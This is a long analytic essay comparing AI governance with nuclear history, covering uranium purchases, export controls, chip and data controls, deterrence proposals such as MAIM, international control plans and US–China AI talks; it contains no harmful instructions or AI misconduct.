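Economists have a standard formula for the power of a supplier that dominates a market without owning all of it. Kaplow and Shapiro (2007), in *Antitrust*, a survey of the economics behind competition law, derive it from the observation that such a supplier can sell only what buyers want minus what its rivals produce. If it raises its price, it loses sales both because buyers cut back and because rivals produce more. Let s be the supplier's share of the market. Let e be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which total purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. Let f be the elasticity of outside supply, the percentage by which rivals' output grows. A 1 percent price rise then costs the supplier

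(e + (1 − s)f) / s

percent of its own sales. The most profitable markup, measured as the part of the price that exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, is one divided by that figure:

markup = s / (e + (1 − s)f)

Setting e and f to 1, which is only an assumption, gives these results for the first and last rows of Groves's table:

0.97 / (1 + 0.03 × 1) ≈ 0.94

0.35 / (1 + 0.65 × 1) ≈ 0.21

A supplier with a 97 percent share could charge about 17 times its cost, but one with 35 percent could charge only about 1.3 times its cost. The second figure is a rough guide, because Groves was counting ore in the ground and the formula needs shares of sales. The model also assumes that all the ore is equally good and that every customer pays the same price. Still, it shows why the last row of the table should have worried Groves more than the first row reassured him. If a supplier with 97 percent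 charges a very high price or refuses to sell, other countries have a reason to mine poor ore, and the supplier's share then falls towards 35 percent.

Even the larger figure did not stop the Soviet Union. The formula assumes a seller who wants profit and buyers who give up when the price gets too high. Groves did not want to sell Stalin any uranium, even at 17 times its cost, and Stalin was willing to spend almost any amount of money and sacrifice almost any number of prisoners to get it elsewhere. When a state ignores cost, what matters is whether it can get enough ore for a bomb, which can't be determined from market share alone. If the world produced 10,000 tons a year, a rival with only 3 percent of it would have 300 tons, three times the Trust's minimum.

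China's position in chips is similar in some ways. It makes only a few percent as much AI computing power as the United States, yet DeepSeek needed only about 2,000 chips to train its V3 model. A government that ignores cost can also use worse chips in larger numbers, much as the Soviet Union used worse ore. But a country trying to stay near the frontier in AI needs more computing power each year, because the frontier keeps moving. The Soviet Union needed only enough uranium for a bomb, which worked no matter how many the Americans had.

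### Guarding the plants instead of the mines

Uranium turned out to be fairly common, and ore alone doesn't make a bomb. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction. Uranium for weapons is usually about 90 percent uranium-235, and raising the proportion is called enrichment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for a bomb. That amount is in about 27.8 kilograms of 90 percent uranium. If the plant leaves 0.3 percent in its waste, it has to start with

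27.8 × (90 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 6,070 kilograms

of natural uranium, or about 6 tonnes. The world's mines now produce roughly 60,000 tonnes a year, so a country could make a bomb from a ten-thousandth of one year's output. No buyer could hope to keep quantities that small out of everyone else's hands.

An enrichment plant is much harder to get than 6 tonnes of uranium. So is a reprocessing plant, which chemically extracts plutonium, the other common bomb material, from used reactor fuel. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on what nuclear equipment to sell, and they are especially reluctant to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology. Restricting these sales became a central part of non-proliferation,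 the effort to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons.

Technology has slipped past these controls too. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, from the Netherlands to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The physicist R. Scott Kemp has argued that many states could build simple centrifuges without foreign help. If he is right, export controls explain less of the bomb's slow spread than people assume. States also had other reasons to hold back, such as alliances with a nuclear power and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But only nine states have nuclear weapons 80 years after the first test, so controls, promises and threats together have worked far better than Groves's purchases did.

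### Is a chip more like ore or a centrifuge?

An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares computing power with uranium. Its main diagram shows the two production processes side by side. Miners dig up ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and plants enrich it to a low or high level. Similarly, factories turn materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some level of ability. Both processes are slow, expensive and potentially open to monitoring.

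A footnote to the appendix revises the comparison by matching chips to centrifuges, since both do the processing, and data centres to enrichment plants. Data then corresponds to uranium, the material being processed. On this reading, someone repeating Groves's project today would buy up the world's text rather than its chips, and would fail for similar reasons. A rival with plenty of chips can get more out of the text it has by repeating or rewriting it, much as uranium can be extracted from low-grade ore.

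Uranium, chips, data and weights differ in several ways that affect how well controls could work.

| | Uranium | AI chips | Training data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ore is common; bomb-grade material is rare | Few companies can make the best ones | Public text is plentiful; some private records are unique | As scarce as their owner keeps them |
| Detectability | Radiation lets inspectors identify and measure it | Large data centres are visible, but loose chips are not | Almost none | Almost none |
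| Copying | Impossible | A rival has to make its own | Easy | Easy |
| Wear | Remains usable for centuries | Fail or become outdated within several years | None, though some goes out of date | None, though better models overtake them |
| Civilian demand | Power stations, mostly at low enrichment | Nearly all demand | Nearly all demand | Nearly all demand |
| Threshold of usefulness | Enough for one bomb | No fixed number; fewer are needed each year for the same result | No fixed amount; each addition tends to help less | One complete copy, and chips to run it |

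Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in two respects. Sastry and colleagues report that each dual-use good (one with both civilian and military uses) that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some stages of chip production depend on a single company. Chips also need replacing, while a stolen kilogram of bomb-grade uranium will still be dangerous in a hundred years. If a country's chips last five years on average and it can't replace them, it loses about a fifth of them every year, so a control that let through many chips of one generation may still work on the next.

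Chips are harder to find, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them the way they can detect nuclear material. But highly enriched uranium is also hard to detect, because it gives off little radiation and a smuggler can shield it. The more serious problem is that chip inspectors have no equivalent of the measurements that show whether a plant has enriched its uranium to 4 percent or 90 percent. They could count the chips in a building and still not know what someone was training on them. The building itself is easier to find. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a photograph of a 960-megawatt data-centre campus beside the nuclear power station that supplies it, and the campus is as hard to hide as the power station.

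Civilian demand is a bigger obstacle. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts the comparison between chips and enrichment but argues that the important similarities stop there, because AI has no sharp line like the one between civil and military nuclear programmes. The nuclear line isn't perfectly sharp either, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, but inspectors can tell which was made. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also considers the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model, because its inspectors monitor the ingredients of chemical weapons, many of which ordinary factories use. This may be the better comparison for chips, since controls on them have to leave room for a large, legitimate trade.

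The comparison with uranium fails for model weights. If a developer or a thief publishes the weights, anyone with moderate expertise can skip the enormous cost of training. Nuclear technology has no equivalent, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. An enrichment plant's product can't be sent by e-mail. Because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, controls on chips would then do more to limit how many copies someone could run than to stop them from having the model at all.

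### Is the comparison worth making?

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think the nuclear analogy does more harm than good. They argue that AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear fission matters geopolitically mainly for weapons and provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. They also say that no input to AI can be withheld the way enriched uranium and plutonium can. Chips come closest, but smugglers get them into China, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Finally, even one old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas a somewhat better AI model makes it only somewhat stronger. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can get only from them. They would instead build on bodies that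 set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

The essay's point about withholding inputs is weaker than it looks, because it contrasts knowledge that anyone can copy with nuclear technology's "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". Groves thought of uranium in the same way, and he was wrong. The materials that stayed scarce were the ones made in difficult industrial plants, as advanced chips are. In a related objection below the essay, a reader who claims to have worked on non-proliferation agreements in the 1970s and 1980s wrote that, with nine nuclear-armed countries, the ability to restrict uranium and plutonium had "long been lost". The reader agreed with the essay's broad aims but saw a different contrast with AI. Each superpower knew roughly what weapons the other had, and knew that no third country could quickly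 build a comparable stockpile, whereas nobody has such a clear picture of AI.

Horowitz and Kahn make a stronger case about usefulness. A non-proliferation regime has a clear test of success, since a state either has the bomb or doesn't. Chip controls can only delay a rival's AI or make it worse. Horowitz and Kahn accept that this can give the controlling country a window of time, and say the real policy question is how to use it. They also accept that superintelligence, if it is possible, might bring a sudden advantage like the bomb's. People who expect such an advantage soon therefore have a better reason to study nuclear history than people who expect steady improvement.

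Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, defends the comparison differently. Her 2025 paper, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the early years of the bomb, when scientists and governments first tried to control it. Others look at deterrence and rivalry between states, international institutions, or safety rules for nuclear power stations. She found that many of these works don't depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. They use nuclear history as a source of concepts for describing rivalry, past proposals that widen the range of what people are willing to discuss, and lessons from failures. If a policy worked for uranium but wouldn't work for AI, it is useful to find out why.

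This defence risks making the analogy impossible to criticise, since the differences between almost any two things can teach something, though Hatz does say that the two cases need some common ground. Her sample also favours the analogy, because she left out works that discussed it without making recommendations for AI, and much of the harshest criticism appeared in magazines and newspapers. But her argument fits the story of the Combined Development Trust well. The differences between chips and ore suggest checking, before relying on a large market share, how much a determined rival could produce if it ignored cost and whether it might find a source that nobody has counted.

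### Bomb designs and training data

Training data is more like a nuclear bomb design than like uranium. Data and designs are both easy to copy, but neither is enough by itself, since a state with a perfect design still needs fissile material and a company with perfect training data still needs chips.

The United States protects such information with a legal category called Restricted Data, created by the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It now covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Most official secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that the law applies from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a secret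 document.

The 1946 act applied to allies too. It ended most of the exchange of nuclear information between the United States and Britain, although British scientists had helped build the first bomb and the two countries were still buying uranium together through the Trust. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could build nuclear weapons without American help.

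Spies and ordinary physicists have both got around the secrecy. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, thanks to Klaus Fuchs and other spies, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in less than three years. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, it had drawings of a Chinese warhead from Khan's network, but it had no bomb because it had never managed to enrich the uranium.

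American courts have never settled whether the government may stop people from publishing nuclear secrets they work out for themselves. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the idea together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article in March, but the government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The magazine published the article in November, after the lawsuit had drawn far more attention to it than the magazine could have.

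Hatz describes disagreement over what this record means for AI. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from the Soviet spying that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first bombs, would leak its main ideas, so its rivals would stay close behind. He therefore rejects plans to leave safety research until just before somebody builds very powerful AI, because too little time would remain to do it. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the first attempts to control the bomb, add that secrecy can make an organisation's own decisions worse and destroy the trust that cooperation needs. Katja Grace, who studied Leó Szilárd's prewar efforts to persuade physicists to keep quiet about fission, finds that he had limited or ambiguous success.

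In one way, training data should be harder to steal than a bomb design. The important parts of a design may fit on a few pages, which a spy can memorise, but a thief who wants a factory's records has to copy a great many of them. However, a rival can distil a model that is on sale by training another model on its outputs, while a bomb stored in a bunker reveals little about its design.

### Dangerous biological data

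Nobody could make ordinary text or code "born secret" without shutting down much of the internet. It would be more realistic to restrict a narrow category of laboratory results that link particular changes in a virus to how easily it spreads or how well it evades vaccines. A model trained on enough of these results might help someone design a more dangerous virus, and very few people need the data for anything else.

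An earlier attempt to withhold such results failed. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two research teams that had made bird flu spread between ferrets to leave key details out of their papers. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and journals published revised versions of both papers that year. One difficulty was that nobody had a practical way to give the details only to the scientists who needed them. The genomes of many dangerous viruses, including smallpox, have been public for decades.

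AI developers can still leave such data out of their training sets. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model did badly on them as a result. But its weights are public, and later in 2025 Black, Hanke and colleagues restored some of the missing ability by training it further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. It could then pick out coronavirus variants that evade immunity, though only slightly better than guessing.

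For text, the results are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about biological weapons from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model's general abilities did not suffer, and it still lacked the removed knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. It could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. Removing data therefore makes a published model safer as long as the material is hard to find elsewhere, which again depends on controlling the data.

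In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed controlling biological data with "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle germs. Most of the data would stay open. The strictest levels would cover a small amount of data that could teach a model about the most dangerous traits of viruses, and approved researchers would work with it on secure systems. Scientists could tell what these rules forbid more easily than with Restricted Data, because the rules would cover specific measurements instead of every idea on a subject.

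Restricting biological data to approved researchers would work best for experiments that nobody has done yet, because there are no copies of the data to recall. It would also give whoever approves the researchers a say over who may build the most capable biological models, including models for designing vaccines. A laboratory in a country without the rule could still do the same experiment and publish the results.

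## Do nuclear deterrence and international control offer a model for rivalry over AI?

Controls on chips and data may slow a rival, but they would still leave both the United States and China with advanced AI. Cold War rivals who could not disarm each other relied partly on deterrence and partly on agreements to share technology and allow inspections. There are now proposals to apply both approaches to AI. The proposal to deter a race by threatening sabotage has serious gaps, mainly because neither side could be sure when to act. Sharing technology in exchange for limits verified by inspection looks more promising, at least for chips. So far the two countries have agreed only on much smaller steps.

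### From assured destruction to assured malfunction

Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, means that each side could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise nuclear attack, so neither can gain by attacking first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited their missile defences, because a country that expected to stop the retaliation might be more willing to start a war.

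*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar balance for AI, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It argues that no great power would wait while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival might use it to gain a decisive advantage or might lose control of it. A threatened state would disable the project first, and if all states knew this, none would try to dominate. Sabotage could begin with covert interference in training runs and escalate to missile strikes. To make the balance safer, states would explain in advance what would provoke them and build data centres far from cities.

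MAD punishes an attack after it happens, whereas MAIM stops a project before it succeeds. For this reason Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reject criticisms that simply list features of MAD that MAIM lacks. They also have a modest aim, which is to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years while states develop better ways to check on each other. Even so, MAIM has four requirements:

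1. A state can see its rival's project.
2. It can tell when the project becomes dangerous.
3. It can disable the project.
4. The rival believes that it would.

### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

Frontier data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that they are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that most laboratories guard their secrets badly. But seeing a rival's data centre doesn't reveal what the rival is doing inside it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that better algorithms may matter as much as chips and are much harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Arnold adds that spying to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it, so monitoring could raise tensions.

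Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose a rival makes one in 5 percent of years. If spies notice 90 percent of real bids, and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 percent

A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times out of three, but if it waited for proof, it might act too late.

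The second requirement is harder to meet than the first. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask where China should draw the line if the United States approaches superintelligence in many small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months or years. Both estimates are guesses, because nobody has seen recursion happen, and a government would have to base its security on one of them.

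Hendrycks and Khoja also say that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without defining "devastating", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. That is a fair point about vague threats, but everybody would notice a national blackout. Laboratories already use AI in their research, so outsiders might not notice when that research stopped needing humans.

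### What the attacks on Gulf data centres show

On 1 March 2026 Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Amazon divides its Emirates region into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the attack knocked out two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article cites the Uptime Institute, which called the attack the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

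Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the sites for supporting American military and intelligence networks, The Free Press Journal reports. Iran struck Amazon in Bahrain again later that month and threatened other data centres in the region.

The attacks show that a state with fairly cheap drones can openly disable large commercial data centres, but they are much weaker evidence about whether MAIM would work. Iran was already at war with the United States, so it had less to fear from escalation than a country at peace would. It attacked cloud services used by banks and businesses, and there is no public evidence that it interrupted the training of a frontier model. The targets were also close enough to reach with Shahed drones, which can fly roughly 2,000 kilometres. OpenAI's site in Texas is more than 10,000 kilometres from China and on the territory of a nuclear power.

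Destroying enough computing power to matter would also take more than three buildings. If a country's computing power doubles every year, an attack that destroys a share x of it sets the country back by

log₂(1 / (1 − x)) years

Destroying half sets it back a year. An attacker would have to destroy about a third to cancel a seven-month lead, the average gap between American and Chinese models. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates an argument he made with two colleagues at RAND that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a powerful state could instead disrupt the supply chain for AI chips, which is fragile enough to block for months or years. A cyberattack that quietly corrupted one important training run might do more harm than a missile, but the attacker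 could not be sure in advance that it would work.

### Would the rival believe the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that a country can deter the sabotage itself. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat as proof that vague deterrence works. If it has protected the American power grid, it would presumably protect American data centres too.

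The RAND critique adds that a state may lose little by ignoring the threat. If it stops, it gives up its project, and if it continues and its rival attacks, it loses the same project. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 times what the project costs, and that rivals successfully sabotage the project with probability q. When sabotage destroys only the project, racing pays as long as

10 × (1 − q) > 1

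so the chance of successful sabotage must exceed 90 percent before a cautious government stops. If the rivals would also do further damage worth 10 times the project, the condition becomes

10 × (1 − q) − 10 × q > 1

and a 45 percent chance is enough. The numbers are invented, but they show the problem with a limited threat. It deters only if it is almost certain to succeed, and a larger threat brings the danger of a larger war.

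Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also argue that sabotage deters even if the victim can't tell who did it. That may be true when covert sabotage is only a nuisance, but they want early attacks to warn the victim that it has crossed a line. The victim could easily misread such a warning if it doesn't know who sent it and the line was never stated.

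*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence but also argues that it would become dangerously unstable if developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, because only the threat of missiles would remain. The paper expects deterrence to slow AI for a while but not to stop it permanently.

Much of this disagreement depends on what would happen without MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will be tempted to attack each other's AI projects anyway, so agreed warnings and escalation steps can only help. Mazarr thinks neither government currently sees the competition that way, and that announcing such threats would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He expects advanced AI to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give rivals time to adjust. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's projects while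 dispersing and protecting their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whoever leads it.

Mazarr's view has fit events better so far, but it relies on AI progress staying gradual. If progress suddenly accelerated, the promises he proposes would be harder to trust, but MAIM's warnings would also come too late. MAIM's critics mostly accept its most practical parts, such as talks about what each side fears and ways of checking on large data centres.

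### The plan to put the atom under one owner

The most ambitious plan for shared control of nuclear technology was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which the US State Department published in March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. It was named after the diplomat Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who led its expert advisers. The advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, doubted that inspectors could control nuclear plants owned by rival governments, because the same plant could serve peaceful or military purposes. They proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, while countries could do safer work under licence.

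This would have made the inspectors' job much easier. Any government running its own enrichment plant would have been breaking the rules, so inspectors wouldn't have had to prove what the plant was for. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so if one government had seized the plants on its soil, others would still have had plants on theirs.

Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones, with controls afterward. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes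 to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and no plan could work without Soviet participation.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons and knowledge. Without a veto, it would also have faced a UN in which most members sided with Washington. The Americans would not disarm based only on a promise. Stalin probably wanted his own bomb whatever Baruch offered, so a more generous plan might have failed too.

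In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe draw mixed lessons from these negotiations. A frightening new technology can win broad support for proposals that would normally seem absurd, but some of that support is weak or cynical, and some people back a plan because they expect the other side to refuse it. Technical experts can be very influential if they understand politics, and governments mostly improvise instead of following a grand strategy. Advocates of international control of AI should therefore prepare a detailed plan before a crisis, and should not mistake early enthusiasm for a commitment.

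Nearly all demand for AI chips is civilian, so an AI authority that owned every large AI data centre would own much of the world's cloud industry, a problem that nuclear control did not raise in 1946. The authority could more plausibly run only the very largest training projects, but it would still face the 1946 problem of who moves first. China would have to admit inspectors while the United States kept better chips, and the United States would have to share its lead before it knew whether the inspections worked.

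### What happened to the junior partner

Britain thought it already had a sharing agreement with the United States. In Quebec in 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed to cooperate on the bomb and not to use it against others without each other's consent. In September 1944, they privately agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. Congress did not know about the 1944 agreement when it passed the 1946 law that ended this cooperation.

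In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Britain still had some bargaining power with the United States, because it was entitled to a share of the uranium the two countries bought together. In 1948 it let the Americans have the Congo's entire output for two years and gave up its say over the use of the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of information. Its scientists' knowledge helped much less in these talks, since the Americans already had it.

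A country that joins an AI alliance should learn from both mistakes. A president's promise may not survive the next law or the next president, so access to chips or models needs a firmer legal basis. A partner that hands over its data has little to bargain with afterwards, while one that supplies new data, machines or minerals each year can withhold them. Britain eventually regained full cooperation by building its own bomb, but very few countries could do the equivalent in AI.

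### Access in exchange for restraint

After shared ownership failed, Eisenhower used his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 to offer other countries help in using nuclear energy. The IAEA began work in 1957. The United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries in return for promises of peaceful use.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised them help with it. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. In 1963 Kennedy had feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are only nine today, though the treaty is just one of the reasons.

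The bargain has had two serious failures. Iraq signed the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War, because until then they had mostly checked the sites that Iraq declared. North Korea joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sharing technology can also spread the ability to misuse it. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also felt threatened.

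Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), an essay in Lawfare, adapts the bargain to AI. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating their own frontier developers and to sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also commit to working together to stop outsiders from undercutting these commitments, which would depend on their ability to withhold chips and cloud computing from countries that refused to take part.

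Chips suit this kind of bargain better than reactors in one respect. A reactor can run for decades, but chips soon need replacing, so the supplier keeps its leverage for as long as it leads in making them. That also makes the bargain risky for the customer, which must keep trusting the supplier. Pax Silica calls for little restraint from its members in developing models, so it is at most the beginning of such a bargain.

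O'Keefe's bargain would also require countries to give up more than the treaty did. Most countries that signed the treaty gave up a weapon they did not have and could prosper without, whereas a country that gave up training frontier models might lose part of its future industry. Subsidised computing time would appeal to countries that could never build such models anyway, but it would not persuade China, which can build them. For China, the bargain would also have to include limits on American developers.

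### What could inspectors check?

IAEA inspectors work a little like accountants. They compare the nuclear material that a plant should have with what they measure. Inspectors could do the same for chips:

missing chips = chips delivered − chips retired − chips found

If a country received 100,000 chips and scrapped 4,000, and inspectors found 95,200, then 800 would be missing. Those 800 chips would be trivial for a company like Google, but enough to train a model like Olmo 3. Counting would therefore reveal a large secret cluster much more reliably than a small one. It would also miss any chips that a country made and never declared.

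A chip could help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded question, and only that chip can give the right answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most

300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres

away. A late reply proves nothing, since the network may simply have been slow. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location-checking software along these lines. An inspector would still have to make sure that nobody had copied the secret code from the chip.

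Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors would repeat short parts of it to see whether the records explained the snapshots. They would not need to check every chip. If they tested a random one in 2,000, the chance of catching at least one chip from an illegal run on 10,000 chips would be

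1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99 percent

For a run on 1,000 chips it would be only 39 percent. The system also assumes that the chips' software is secure and that developers keep genuine snapshots of their ordinary work. Nobody has yet shown that these assumptions hold between two hostile states.

Inspectors cannot keep count of data, because it can be copied while the original stays in place. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) shows how a developer could prove which data it used to train a model. In one test, an inspector checks the model for signs of the declared examples, because models briefly memorize recent training examples unusually well. This could help to confirm that a biological model had not been trained on forbidden virus data. But the developer has to cooperate and reveal a great deal, and the test cannot detect copies of the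 data kept elsewhere. An agreement could set rules for the data used to train a declared model, but it could not establish that a country had given up a data set.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In late September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China confirmed both arrangements (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*), but it also wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

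Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would be useful because neither side would have to reveal its models. The incident channel needs more preparation than a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

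Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included it. The terms "major" and "involvement" are also vague, and neither side could easily check whether the other's commanders were simply approving what a machine recommended.

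Neither government has publicly offered to limit its chips, its training runs or the abilities of its models. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent called an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China promised more cooperation on AI after Shenzhen, but its commerce ministry had threatened that week to retaliate against the new American chip rules (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The two leaders may talk again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

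### Which precedents are worth copying?

The incident channel has a good precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline required neither side to give up a weapon. Two months later they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. If they had insisted on a complete ban, they would probably have got no ban at all.

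The first agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, capped the number of launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. An AI agreement could likewise start by capping the size of the largest data centres, whose buildings and power supplies are visible from outside. Inspectors could later account for chips, as the IAEA does for nuclear material, if the two sides trusted each other enough to admit them. The non-proliferation bargain offers a usable model for countries without frontier developers, provided they get a dependable supply in return.

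The main lesson of the Baruch Plan is that an agreement should not require one side to expose itself long before the other does. MAD is an even worse guide. It became fairly stable because both sides could survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas under MAIM, governments would have to strike first on uncertain evidence.

Even the 1972 agreement had a flaw that an AI version would share. It limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries kept adding warheads without breaking it. Better algorithms would similarly let developers get more from a capped data centre. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a cap would have to fall by about two thirds each year to hold that ability steady, and both governments would have to agree to each new cap.
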